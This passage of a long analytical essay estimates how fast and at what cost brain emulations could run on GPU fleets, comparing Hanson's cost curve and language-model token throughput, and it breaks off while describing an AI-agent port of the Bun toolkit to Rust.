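The memo leaves out the memory traffic from updating the neurons themselves. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations have four changing quantities per compartment, so a neuron with five compartments has twenty. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they take 40 bytes to read and another 40 to write back. For 4.3 million neurons, that is 344 megabytes per step, which an H100 takes 115 microseconds to move. Unless the chip can avoid fetching every neuron at every step, the emulation runs slightly slower than real time even without sending any spikes.

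The chips could avoid this by synchronising less often. The memo has them all synchronise every 0.1 milliseconds, but a spike in a living brain often takes a millisecond or more to travel and cross a synapse. If no spike can affect neurons on another chip sooner than that, each chip can run ten steps before it needs spikes from the others. It can fetch a batch of neurons, advance them ten steps and write them back once, which cuts the average time per step from 115 microseconds to about 11. Lu and colleagues exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond even when they calculate in finer steps. Some neighbouring neurons affect each other faster, a few through direct electrical contacts, and the operators would have to keep those on the same chip.

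The measured run gives another reason for caution. A speed of 5× is about 325 times faster than the run's 0.015×. The memo's fleet has 1.4 times as many chips as Lu and colleagues used, and each has nearly four times the memory bandwidth and six times the arithmetic speed. The better hardware explains a factor of five to nine, depending on whether bandwidth or arithmetic speed matters more. Event-driven updating can't explain much of the rest, because the measured run already skipped silent synapses. Better software and faster networks would have to provide the remaining factor of roughly 35 to 60, for a model with more synapses and much more complicated neurons. The earlier arithmetic suggests that there is room for that much improvement, since the GPUs spent so little of their time on useful memory traffic, but no one has shown how to achieve it.

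### Ten times as many chips

The memo is meant to estimate the cost per emulation, so it uses the fewest chips that can hold the brain. A project that prioritizes speed could spread the same brain over 200,000 H100s, but at $2 per chip-hour this would raise the cost from $40,000 to $400,000 an hour.

Each chip would then hold 430,000 neurons and need 1.1 microseconds per step for their arithmetic. When Lu and colleagues tested a fixed model of the cortex, computing time fell almost in proportion as they increased the number of GPUs from 100 to 1,000. Each chip's neurons would take up only about 17 megabytes, which a modern GPU can keep in its cache instead of fetching from main memory.

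Communication does not shrink in the same way. If a steps' worth of neuron arithmetic takes a microseconds and one exchange of spikes takes c microseconds, then

speed factor = 100 ÷ (a + c) with an exchange every step

speed factor = 1,000 ÷ (10a + c) with an exchange every simulated millisecond

| Chips | Spike exchange | c = 1 microsecond | c = 10 microseconds | c = 50 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
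| 20,000 | Every 0.1 ms | 8× | 5× | 1.6× |
| 20,000 | Every 1 ms | 9× | 8× | 6× |
| 200,000 | Every 0.1 ms | 47× | 9× | 2× |
| 200,000 | Every 1 ms | 81× | 47× | 16× |

These values are upper limits because they ignore memory traffic and assume that the neuron arithmetic runs at its peak rate. If the chips exchange spikes at every step with a realistic delay, using ten times as many chips less than doubles the speed. If they exchange spikes once a millisecond instead, the extra chips increase the speed much more.

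Memory traffic sets a lower ceiling for the larger fleet. With ten times the chips, it has ten times the bandwidth, so it could run the pruned brain at 10× to 30× if neurons fire once a second. But 200,000 chips have more than enough memory for all the synapses, so the operators wouldn't need to prune, and the unpruned brain would run at about 5× to 17×. Both ranges fall to a third if neurons fire three times a second.

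The remaining obstacle is the network between the chips. If the chips exchange spikes every simulated millisecond, running at 20× real time leaves 50 microseconds for spikes from 200,000 chips to cross several switches and reach the right destinations. In the human-sized run, the same cycle took 65 milliseconds, over a thousand times longer.

The volume of messages is a problem as well as the delay. A neuron contacts about 2,000 others, and in the worst case each of them sits on a different chip. At 4 bytes a message and one spike a second per neuron, a chip in the smaller fleet would then receive 34 gigabytes a second at 1× and 172 at 5×. The GPUs in the measured run shared links that gave each of them about 6 gigabytes a second. Most connections in the brain are short, so placing neighbouring neurons together would cut this traffic considerably, though the traffic over long fibres between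 distant regions would remain. In a talk summarised by Foresight Institute, Michael Andregg complained that estimates of the computing power for emulation often overlook communication.

Adding more chips eventually stops helping. If the chips exchange signals every simulated millisecond, even infinitely fast arithmetic gives a speed factor of only 1,000 divided by the exchange time in microseconds. That is 20× if the exchange takes 50 microseconds, 100× if it takes 10, and 1,000× if it takes 1. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 metres in a microsecond, so the last case would need a machine compact enough for every signal to cross it within that time, with almost no delay in switches.

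### Simpler neurons

Replacing five-compartment neurons with point neurons cuts the computation per neuron by a factor of about 100, which reduces the 11 microseconds in the timestep calculation to about 0.1. The number of synapses stays the same, as do the memory they fill and most of the traffic they cause, so the 20,000-chip fleet would still run at between 1× and 3×. Simpler neurons help mainly when a project has so many chips, or such fast memory, that neuron computation has become the bottleneck.

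It is uncertain how much fidelity a point-neuron model loses. A real neuron's dendrites, or branches, combine inputs in ways that depend on where each input arrives, and a point neuron does not represent those locations. Lu and colleagues list other features that their model leaves out, including adaptive firing thresholds and about a dozen important types of receptor and ion channel. A simple model might reproduce a brain's average activity very well and still lose whatever distinguishes one mathematician from another.

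Detail may also require more computation than the memo's estimate includes. Wang and Aimone expect that adding learning and dendrites could eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses, whereas in the memo synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic before event-driven updating. If Wang and Aimone are right, the 11-microsecond figure is too low and simpler neurons would matter much more.

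Longer timesteps are another shortcut. Steps of 1 millisecond require a tenth as many neuron updates as steps of 0.1 milliseconds. When Lu and colleagues compared 1-millisecond steps with 1-microsecond steps, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% over one simulated second, and the error tended to grow over longer periods. That was accurate enough for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds.

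The effect of such an error on a person is harder to predict. Living brains are noisy, and a few neurons firing a millisecond late does not change someone's character. An error that preserves the overall pattern of activity may be harmless. One that consistently shifts which synapses strengthen would add up over months of learning, so a one-second test is too short to show which kind of error an emulation has.

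### Dedicated hardware

General-purpose GPUs suit brain simulation poorly because they work best when thousands of identical calculations read neighbouring pieces of memory. Wang and Aimone suggest that simulators may have to move to neuromorphic chips, which are designed around neurons and spikes. Lu and colleagues grant that existing neuromorphic systems, such as SpiNNaker, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, might support large simulations, but they point to a shortage of hardware and the brain's irregular long-range wiring as obstacles.

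The greatest gain would come from storing each synapse's data next to the circuit that uses it, so that memory traffic no longer limits the speed. Memory on the processor is fast but takes up a lot of silicon, which limits how much fits on a chip. If a chip could hold one gigabyte, storing 2 petabytes of synapse data would take two million chips, and spikes would have to travel between them.

Analog chips such as the BrainScaleS systems go further by making each neuron a physical circuit, whose voltage obeys an equation like a living neuron's but changes much faster. No processor works through timesteps, so a neuron runs as fast in a large system as in a small one. But the speed of light still limits communication between neurons, because at 1,000× a spike that takes a millisecond to reach its target in the brain must arrive within a microsecond.

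Analog circuits also lock in the neuron model when they are manufactured. If neuroscientists later found that learning depends on a molecular process the designers had left out, the operators could not add it with new software. No two analog circuits are exactly alike, so someone would have to tune billions of them to match a scan. Early emulations would need frequent corrections to their learning rules, which favours programmable machines at first, even if they are slower.

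### Distillation

Distillation means training a neural network to imitate another system, in this case an emulation. The student network can use dense matrix multiplication, which AI chips do best, and leave out whatever the work doesn't require. It doesn't need to have 86 billion neurons or follow the brain's wiring.

There is some reason to think the reduction in computation could be large. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate for the computation behind the brain's cognitive work, which the memo cites, is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The memo's simulation needs about 600 times as much, even after all its reductions. At Carlsmith's figure, real-time thought would take the ordinary arithmetic of about eight H100s, and 100 times real-time speed would take about 770, provided that the work could be spread across them without long waits. But Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough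 for an efficient method without supplying the method, and the memo found no useful bound on how far distillation would compress an emulation.

How hard it is to distil the emulation depends heavily on what data the student can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, each region's incoming and outgoing spikes provide a huge amount of training data, and developers could replace the regions one at a time. If developers can only use what the emulation says and does, they get far less information from each hour of running it. The memo's author thinks a few seconds of behaviour could probably be distilled at reasonable cost, but is much less confident about months or years.

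A research project needs the student to reproduce behaviour over long periods, and that behaviour takes time to record. To show the student how a researcher's views change over ten years, the original emulation must live through ten subjective years, which takes more than three calendar years at 3×. Extra copies would supply more examples but would not shorten the wait. A project that needed distillation to get its speed would first have to spend a good part of its available time at the original speed, unless what the student learned from short recordings also applied over long periods.

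A student trained only on behaviour is a simulation of the researcher and shares the diary-trained language model's weakness on unfamiliar problems. A student built region by region keeps more of the brain's organisation, so it has a better claim to be an emulation. Either kind must reproduce how she learns as well as what she knows, or the result is a very fast frozen emulation.

### A range of speeds

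| Speed factor | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| About 0.015× | The measured run: 14,012 GPUs, point neurons firing at 7 Hz, no learning |
| 0.3× to 3× | 20,000 H100s, detailed neurons firing at 1 to 3 Hz, about 40% of synapses deleted, memory at 10 to 30% of its full rate |
| 5× | The same fleet with nearly perfect arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and much more efficient memory access |
| 5× to 30× | 200,000 H100s, neurons firing at 1 Hz, a spike exchange every simulated millisecond that takes no more than about 20 microseconds |
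| 100× to 1,000× | Purpose-built machines that store synapses beside the circuits that use them and exchange spikes in 10 microseconds or less |
| Unknown, possibly above 100× | A distilled network that still thinks and learns like the original |

Every row except the first assumes software that uses its hardware far better than any human-scale simulator has so far. On general-purpose chips, about 1× is a reasonable central guess for the first detailed emulation, and 30× is close to the most that adding more of today's kind of chip could achieve. The memo's 5× is between the two, but it is optimistic for the fleet the memo describes.

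Nothing in physics rules out 100×, and future chips with faster memory would raise the speeds in the middle rows. But the case for such speeds at human scale rests on calculation, because the fastest run by Lu and colleagues was 65 times slower than real time. Speeds near the top of the million-fold range that the economist Robin Hanson considers would require the emulation to exchange spikes in about a nanosecond, and light in a fibre travels only 20 centimetres in that time. A machine that fast would have to be about the size of a brain, or replace the brain's wiring with something more compact.

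## What each increase in speed costs

A fleet of 200,000 chips costs ten times as much to rent as a fleet of 20,000. If an emulation runs ten times faster on the larger fleet, an hour of its thought costs the same on either, and the project gets its results sooner. If it runs only twice as fast, an hour of thought costs five times as much. According to the best-known analysis, the price of an hour of thought would stay flat up to about a million times human speed. On current chips, with favourable assumptions, it stays flat only between about 3 and 30 times human speed.

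### Hanson's cost curve

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy in which brain emulations are cheap to make and do most of the work. Employers choose how fast each worker runs, so Hanson needs a price for speed.

He reasons that because billions of neurons work at the same time, an operator can divide them among many processors. Neurons are also slow compared with electronics, so each processor has plenty of time to simulate its share. To double the speed, the operator buys twice as many processors and gives each one half as many neurons. The emulation then costs twice as much per hour of clock time but does twice as much thinking, so the cost per hour of thought stays the same.

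The "top cheap" speed is the book's name for the highest speed at which this still roughly holds. Its chapter *Scales* estimates that speed in two ways. The first compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. The second compares reaction times. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, some 10 billion times faster. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 of those switching cycles, the emulation would run a million times faster than a brain.

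Above the top cheap speed, each 1% increase in speed raises the cost by more than 1%. Hanson expects this premium to grow without limit as the emulation approaches a maximum speed, which he has put at perhaps a billion times that of a human.

The figure of 10,000 cycles is an assumption, and it would be hard to meet with detailed neurons. With timesteps of 0.1 milliseconds, 20 milliseconds of brain time takes 200 steps, which leaves 50 cycles per step. The five-compartment neurons in the 2026 memo need 345 arithmetic operations per step, and a single multiplication takes a long chain of switches. The fastest known switch is also much faster than any processor on sale. At an ordinary clock rate of 2 billion cycles a second, 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds, and the same calculation gives a speedup of about 4,000× instead of a million. Even that requires enough processors to work on every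 neuron at once.

### Overheads and energy

Critics of the straight-line part of the curve point out that processors sharing a job lose time exchanging results and waiting for one another. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't be divided limits its speed, however many processors share the rest. In an emulation, the indivisible part includes the time spikes take to cross the network.

One reply is that signals in the brain travel slowly and have to cross the space in between, so an operator could cut the brain into cubes, give each chip one cube, and have it exchange signals only with its six neighbours. With a thousand times as many chips, each cube would have a thousandth of the volume but a hundredth of the surface. At a thousand times the speed, each chip would then do as much arithmetic per second as before, but the traffic across its cube's surface would rise tenfold. With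 a million times as many chips and a million times the speed, the traffic would rise a hundredfold. This overhead grows much more slowly than the speed, so cost could plausibly rise roughly linearly with speed over a wide range if the designers leave enough room for communication. However, dividing the brain into cubes doesn't remove the delay on each link.

Another objection is that raising a chip's clock rate generally increases the energy it uses per operation. A chip's power draw rises with its clock rate and with the square of its voltage, and a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage. If the voltage rises in proportion, doubling the clock rate takes eight times the power for twice the work, so each operation uses four times the energy. Operators can avoid this by adding chips at the same clock rate, but only until every neuron has its own processor, because there is then little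 work left to divide.

In *Scales*, Hanson makes the figure of a million conditional on energy and cooling being cheap enough to use the fastest circuits profitably. Otherwise, he says, the top cheap speed could be lower. He also expects emulations to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware, but this estimate is for reversible chips, an experimental design that recovers most of its energy and uses less of it the slower it runs. Today, an H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs less than 6 cents an hour, or 3% of a $2 hourly rent. For now, nearly all the cost of speed is the cost of the chips.

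### The cost of holding a mind in memory

The straight line also breaks down at low speeds. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains why, in an account of a calculation that Hanson was making for his book. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power, but her brain takes up as much memory as his. Slowing an emulation down therefore saves money on computing and nothing on memory. With M for the hourly cost of the memory and k for the cost of computing one subjective hour,

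cost per wall-clock hour = M + k × s

cost per subjective hour = M ÷ s + k

At high speeds M ÷ s is negligible, so an hour of thought costs about k. At low speeds M ÷ s dominates, and each halving of the speed nearly doubles the cost of an hour of thought. Hanson took the slowest sensible speed to be s = M ÷ k, where memory and computing cost about the same. Using the brain's estimated size and prices at the time, he put this between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. His middle estimate was one ten-billionth, at which an emulation would experience about a year in the time since the universe began.

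The figures in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* put the same point above human speed. Its central estimate is a fleet of 20,000 H100-equivalents (each is hardware equal to one H100 chip), the number needed to hold the synapses in memory. At $2 per chip-hour, the fleet costs $40,000 an hour whether the emulation runs at 1× or at the memo's top speed of 5×, so a subjective hour costs $40,000 at 1× and $8,000 at 5×. Across the memo's full range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, the fleet costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and a subjective hour at 5× costs $4,000 to $16,000.

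The two accounts differ by a factor of tens of billions because they price different kinds of memory. Hanson's slow emulations have a long time to fetch each synapse, so they can be stored on hard disks. An emulation near human speed needs its synapses in the fast memory attached to the chips, and renting 80 gigabytes of that memory requires renting a whole H100. The memo prices ordinary cloud storage at about $20 per terabyte per month, so storing 2 petabytes costs about $55 an hour. Keeping an emulation in fast memory costs about 700 times as much.

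That difference makes pausing worthwhile. An operator who wants one emulation to average 1× saves nothing by running it slowly, but could run it at 5× for a fifth of the day, then move it to storage and use the chips for another emulation. Reading 2 petabytes back into 20,000 chips would take under two minutes if each chip received a gigabyte a second. Five researchers could then share one fleet, each living one subjective day per calendar day and each costing about $8,000 an hour plus storage. Pausing thus makes an emulation's cost roughly proportional to its average speed even below 5×, as in Hanson's curve.

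### Where the savings stop

The memo's fleet can't reach 10×, so going from 5× to 10× requires more chips. At 5×, each timestep lasts 20 microseconds, and the neurons' arithmetic takes 11 of them, leaving 9 for synapses and communication. At 10×, a timestep lasts only 10 microseconds. If synapses and communication still need 9, the arithmetic has to fit into one, which takes 11 times as many chips. That fleet of 220,000 chips would cost $440,000 an hour, and the cost of an hour of thought would rise from $8,000 to $44,000. Adding still more chips couldn't reach 20×, because the 9 microseconds alone would limit the speed to about 11×.

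Exchanging spikes only once every simulated millisecond greatly reduces the hardware needed for a given speed. The next table uses that method and assumes each exchange takes 20 microseconds. It also includes the limit from memory traffic, assuming favourably that neurons fire once a second, the operators have pruned the weakest synapses, and scattered memory access runs at 30% of the chips' full rate. Under these assumptions, a fleet of 20,000 reaches 3×.

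| Speed factor | Chips needed | Cost per wall-clock hour | Cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 3× | 20,000 | $40,000 | $13,300 |
| 10× | 67,000 | $133,000 | $13,300 |
| 30× | 200,000 | $400,000 | $13,300 |
| 40× | 440,000 | $880,000 | $22,000 |
| 45× | 990,000 | $2 million | $44,000 |
| 50× | No number is enough | – | – |

Up to 3×, the project has already paid for the chips, so each increase in speed lowers the cost per unit of thought. From 3× to 30×, memory traffic determines how many chips are needed, so cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects. Beyond 30×, the network takes up most of each simulated millisecond, and the last few multiples of speed cost more than all the earlier ones combined. The cost curve has the same shape as Hanson's, but it becomes steep at speedups in the tens rather than at a million.

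The speed at which the cost starts to rise steeply depends on how fast the network is, and the flat cost below that speed depends on how well the chips use their memory. If they use it at 10% of the full rate, 20,000 chips reach only 1×, and an hour of thought costs $40,000 at every speed from 1× until the steep rise. If neurons fire three times a second, the flat cost triples. The memo's $8,000 is below even the favourable case here because the memo assumes that memory traffic won't slow the emulation at all.

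### The rental price and an earlier estimate

A rate of $2 per chip-hour is low. In 2025, small cloud providers rented out H100s on demand for around $2 an hour, while the largest cloud companies charged $4 or more. At $4, running an emulation costs twice as much, and an hour of thought at the memo's 5× speed costs $16,000. An emulation also needs thousands of chips on one fast network, which is harder to find than single chips at the lowest advertised price.

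Buying the chips might cost less than renting them. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* assumed in 2023 that a machine with four A100s, the generation before the H100, cost about $100,000. That is $25,000 per chip, or about 70 cents an hour over four years of continuous use. Electricity adds a few cents, and buildings, networking, cooling and staff add more. An owner who kept the chips busy could plausibly get below $2 an hour per chip, but not far enough below to change the comparison with human wages.

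The same reader used that price in a rough estimate of what one upload would cost to run. The calculation started from the hardware for a language model like GPT-4, taken to be four A100s, and multiplied it by

- 1,000 for the brain's larger number of synapses
- 2 for the variety of synapses
- 5 for continuous learning
- 2 for the complexity of each synapse
- 10 for slow communication between chips
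- 1.5 for a simulated body and surroundings

The product is 300,000, which gives 1.2 million A100s that would cost $30 billion to buy. They would fill a sphere 16 metres across if packed together with almost no room for cooling, and would give off 300 megawatts of heat. Another reader objected that the brain has only 100 to 200 times as many synapses as such a model has weights, and the first reader admitted that the estimate was ten times too high. The corrected estimate is 120,000 chips for $3 billion. That is about $86,000 an hour over four years, roughly double the memo's central figure.

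The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the multipliers are guesses, and the estimate treats a brain as a very large language model, while the memo counts synapses, bytes and operations. In the same comments, someone else divided the world's computing power, assumed to be about 10²² operations per second, by the requirements in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. That would be enough to run just under 10,000 emulations with simple spiking neurons, but at most one at the next level of detail. The assumed level of detail therefore affects the cost far more than the price of a chip does.

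### Speed or copies from the same chips

A project using a million H100-equivalents for one year, at $2 an hour each, would spend about $17.5 billion on them. By the memo's figures, this hardware would run 50 emulations at 5×, giving each one five years of serial time. Together they would produce 250 researcher-years, at $70 million each. Slowing all 50 to 1× would cut the output to 50 researcher-years for the same total cost.

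The project could also put more chips behind fewer minds. The rows after the first use the favourable assumptions of the earlier table.

| Copies | Speed factor | Researcher-years in one year | Serial time | Cost per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5× (the memo's figure) | 250 | 5 years | $70 million |
| 50 | 3× | 150 | 3 years | $117 million |
| 5 | 30× | 150 | 30 years | $117 million |
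| 2 | 40× | 80 | 40 years | $193 million |
| 1 | 45× | 45 | 45 years | $385 million |

Fifty emulations at 3× and five at 30× do the same amount of work for the same money, but each of the five gets ten times as much serial time. The five also spend less time explaining things to one another, and fewer of them have to learn the background to the problem. But a mistake by one emulation does less damage when there are fifty. Going from five copies at 30× to one at 45× is much harder to justify, since it gives up 105 researcher-years for 15 more years of serial time.

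Hanson's flat stretch is much longer, but he still doesn't expect everyone to run at top speed. Emulations that talk to each other need similar speeds, and the faster they run, the closer together they have to be. He calculates that two emulations at 1,000× need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without noticeable delays. By the same proportion, a team at 30× could spread over about 500 kilometres, so distance matters little at the speeds current chips might reach. Hanson also expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries. An emulation would reach that age in several calendar years at 30× and in months at 1,000×.

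Copies of one person are also cheaper than different people. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain would cost about $4 billion using expansion microscopy and faster optics than current systems combine, or about $100 billion using electron microscopes. Most of this pays for microscopes, which a project can reuse for several years. Scanning fifty people in one year would require fifty sets of microscopes and cost about $200 billion with the cheaper method, more than ten times the cost of running the fifty emulations for that year. Measuring the rules of plasticity would cost another $100 million to $10 billion, depending on how many measurements are needed, though most of that work would probably not have to be repeated for each person. A project on the $17.5 billion budget would therefore run many copies of very few people, and copies of the same person would share the same blind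 spots.

Chip supply is also a limit. The memo takes its figures for the world's AI hardware from the AI 2027 forecast, which projects 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A million of these would be 2.5% of the total, and the memo describes even 1% as a generous allocation for emulations. Renting that many would probably also raise the rental price.

### Emulations and salaries

The memo compares an emulation with a senior knowledge worker who costs $200 an hour. At $8,000 to $40,000 per subjective hour, the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much.

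The true gap is probably wider, because that comparison treats every emulated hour as an hour of work. An employer pays a person for about 2,000 hours a year, or $400,000, and pays nothing while she sleeps, but an emulation occupies its chips even when it is asleep. A full researcher-year costs $70 million at 5×, or 175 times the salary, and $350 million at 1×, or nearly 900 times. Longer working hours would narrow the gap. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day, in which case a working hour at 5× would cost $16,000, or 80 times the human rate.

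He also describes copies he calls spurs, which an employer creates at the start of a workday and ends or retires when it is over. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, but later copies don't inherit what a spur learns from its task. Spurs would suit a researcher's routine jobs, such as checking a proof or reviewing a colleague's experiment, better than the research itself.

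On price alone, nobody would choose emulations. The $17.5 billion that buys 250 emulated researcher-years would cover the salaries of about 44,000 people for a year. Chip rental prices would have to halve more than seven times before a researcher-year at 5× speed cost as little as a year's salary. Cheaper chips might not change the shape of the cost curve much, since Grace notes that the costs of computing and memory have fallen at similar rates.

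Unlike people, though, emulations can be made to think faster, and the money pays for that speed. Take the earlier example of a programme that needs 100 researcher-years, including a sequence of steps that takes ten years. Ten people could finish it in ten years for about $40 million in salaries. Ten emulations at 10× could finish in one year, and on the favourable assumptions they would need 667,000 chips and cost $11.7 billion to run. At 2×, they would take five years and cost $17.5 billion, because the project would spend those five years paying for chips that could run them faster. If memory access achieves only 10% of its full rate, the one-year version costs $35 billion.

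By these figures, finishing nine years earlier costs between about $12 billion and $35 billion, before any spending on scans.

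## How fast and how parallel machine-learning systems are

A project with billions of dollars to spend on chips could use them to run machine researchers instead of brain emulations. Machine researchers are AI agents that do research tasks, and an agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as running code, and read the results. At least one company already runs tens of thousands of agents at a time. Agents write much faster than people talk, but they don't finish work nearly that much faster.

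### One token after another

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A hundred tokens of English make about 75 words. To produce a token, the model passes numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by large matrices of weights, which are numbers set during training. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer, so it can't begin a token until it has finished the one before.

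People sometimes argue that AI must think millions of times faster than a brain because a chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second and a neuron fires at most about a hundred times. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from the time when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip, explains what is wrong with this. One tick accomplishes very little. On an A100, fetching a number from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and from the next cache 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, however small it is, and about 100 microseconds if it is to make good use of the chip's arithmetic. A typical large model has about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each that must follow one another, so one token takes

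200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

and the model writes 50 tokens a second. The essay calls this close to human reading speed, but someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in fewer than six tokens a second.

At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, so the model would generate about 1,100 tokens per second. At that speed, the chip would spend most of its time on overheads and very little on arithmetic.

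Memory bandwidth also limits speed, because the chips have to fetch the weights again for every token. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion one-byte weights, spread over eight H100s, the chips would fetch 400 gigabytes per token. At 3 terabytes a second per chip, that takes 17 milliseconds, which caps the speed at 60 tokens a second. The arithmetic, two operations per weight, would take only about 0.1 milliseconds at full rate, so the chips would spend nearly all their time fetching weights. Many large models reduce this time by using only some of their weights for each token.

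Sixteen chips sharing the fetching would finish it in 8 milliseconds. But the chips also have to combine their partial results after each multiplication, and adding chips doesn't shorten that delay. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds on top of the 4.5 for the multiplication, 200 rounds take 2.9 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 345 tokens a second however many chips are used. The cost of speed therefore follows the same kind of curve as it does for an emulation, flat at first and then steep.

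### Many requests at once

Since the chips spend most of their time waiting for weights, an operator can serve several requests together as a batch. The chips fetch each weight once and apply it to the latest token of every request in the batch. Each request also needs its own cache of intermediate results for the text so far. This cache grows with the text, and the chips have to read all of it for every new token.

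In the example, the weights leave 240 gigabytes free on the eight chips, which is enough for 100 conversations if each one's cache takes 2.4 gigabytes. The table uses the earlier rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Its speeds are upper limits because they leave out communication between chips and the work of reading each prompt.

| Requests served together | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
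|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | $75 |
| 10 | 57 | 570 | $7.85 |
| 100 | 37.5 | 3,750 | $1.20 |

This is why a provider's faster mode costs more. Cutting the batch from 100 requests to 10 makes each answer about 1.5 times as fast but costs 6.6 times as much per token. Serving one request alone is hardly any faster and costs 63 times as much per token as the full batch. Doubling the number of chips to 16 is a cheaper way to add speed. It could give each of the 100 requests 75 tokens a second at the same cost per token, as long as communication between chips takes up little of the time.

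Operators can also get several tokens from one pass of the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, the large model checks them all at once, and the program keeps those before the first one the large model rejects. This works best on predictable text, and a new argument is harder to predict than standard code, so research probably gains less than routine programming.

### Chips designed for speed

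A wafer-scale processor is a single chip about as large as the silicon disc normally cut into many chips. It can store weights beside the arithmetic circuits, which removes most of the wait for memory. A commenter on the essay expected such chips to shorten delays far more than they increase total arithmetic. The layers still have to run in order. If each multiplication took one microsecond, including passing its result to the next, the imaginary model would write 5,000 tokens a second. A model too large for one wafer would also lose time passing results between wafers.

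Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI accelerators, considered a machine built to run one model, with a separate multiplier circuit for every weight. An H100 has about 564,000 multipliers by his count, so a model with 175 billion weights would need as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s. He thought the machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain, assuming a brain works at 1 to 2 kilohertz. The reply was that light needs time to cross so much silicon, and that later layers can't start before earlier ones finish. He answered that the machine could consist of thousands of small chips with separate clocks, joined by optical links.

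Nobody has shown that such a machine would work, but the engineer's reason for not expecting one is that the same silicon earns much more in slower systems that serve many users. A safety project might pay for speed that ordinary customers don't want, but it would have to pay again whenever it switched to a model that didn't fit the hardware.

### Tokens and timesteps

Speech at 150 words a minute is about 3.3 tokens a second. If a language model does 200 multiplications in sequence per token, it needs about 670 sequential steps to produce one second of speech. A brain emulation with a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds needs 10,000 sequential steps to simulate one second.

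The difference between brain emulations and language models comes from what each has to calculate. An emulation has to update every neuron's voltage at each timestep, even while the emulated person sits in silence. A language model uses its trained weights to compute the next token from the text so far in a couple of hundred matrix multiplications, and it computes nothing between requests.

An emulation running at five times human speed has 20 microseconds for each timestep, while a model writing 100 tokens a second has 50 microseconds for each multiplication. The emulation's hardware would therefore have to complete each step more than twice as fast as the model's hardware, even though the emulation would run at only a sixth of the model's speed in human terms.

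Grouping timesteps narrows the gap in how often chips must exchange data. If the emulation's chips exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond, they need 1,000 exchanges per subjective second, not many more than the model's 670. Most of the remaining difference comes from memory traffic. The pruned emulation moves about 6.2 petabytes per simulated second when each synapse receives one spike. The imaginary model fetches 1.3 terabytes of weights for a second's worth of speech, over 4,000 times less, and can use the same fetch for a hundred conversations. Emulations of different people can't share synapse data this way, and copies of the same person could do so only until they began to learn different things.

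### From tokens to human speed

| Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | about 3× | Claude Fable 5 agents porting the program Bun, averaged over 11 days |
| 37.5 | 11× | Calculated: 100 requests sharing eight H100s |
| 50 | 15× | The essay's estimate for well-used A100s |
| 100 | 30× | A round figure for comparison |
| 345 | about 100× | Calculated: the limit with 10-microsecond exchanges |
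| 1,100 | 330× | Calculated: the minimum delay on an A100 |
| 5,000 | 1,500× | Calculated: a wafer-scale chip at one microsecond per multiplication |

Only the first row contains a measurement of agents at work. A speed is also hard to interpret without the model's name, because models with fewer layers write faster but usually worse. In an example from the essay's discussion, GPT-3.5 took less time per token than GPT-4.

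Even for a good model, the ratio of its output speed to the speed of human speech overstates how fast it does research, because reasoning models write long stretches of working before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, a model that wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 1,000-token answer would take three and a half minutes. A person who already knew the answer could say it aloud in five. Someone who had to work it out would need longer, and how much longer would depend on the problem rather than on how fast they talk.

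Mistakes also slow agents down. An agent that needs five attempts to get a proof right wastes four fifths of its tokens, and it may need more tokens to find out which attempt is right. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. This is a counterexample to one discussion participant's claim that AI does every task it can do far faster than people. Models may likewise be slow at first on the hardest alignment problems they can solve.

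Finally, agents spend time waiting for programs to compile, tests to finish and other models to train. If an agent spends half its day waiting, writing infinitely fast would only double its speed. Some waits can't be shortened at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: even an AI that designs its own successors could not learn any sooner what a drug does over decades of use.

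### The port of Bun

A large software project from May 2026 shows how these delays add up. Bun, a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code written in the language Zig. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move them to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 rewrote the code in 11 days. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

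He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Then he set up loops in which one agent translated a file, two looked for faults in the result, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents were working.

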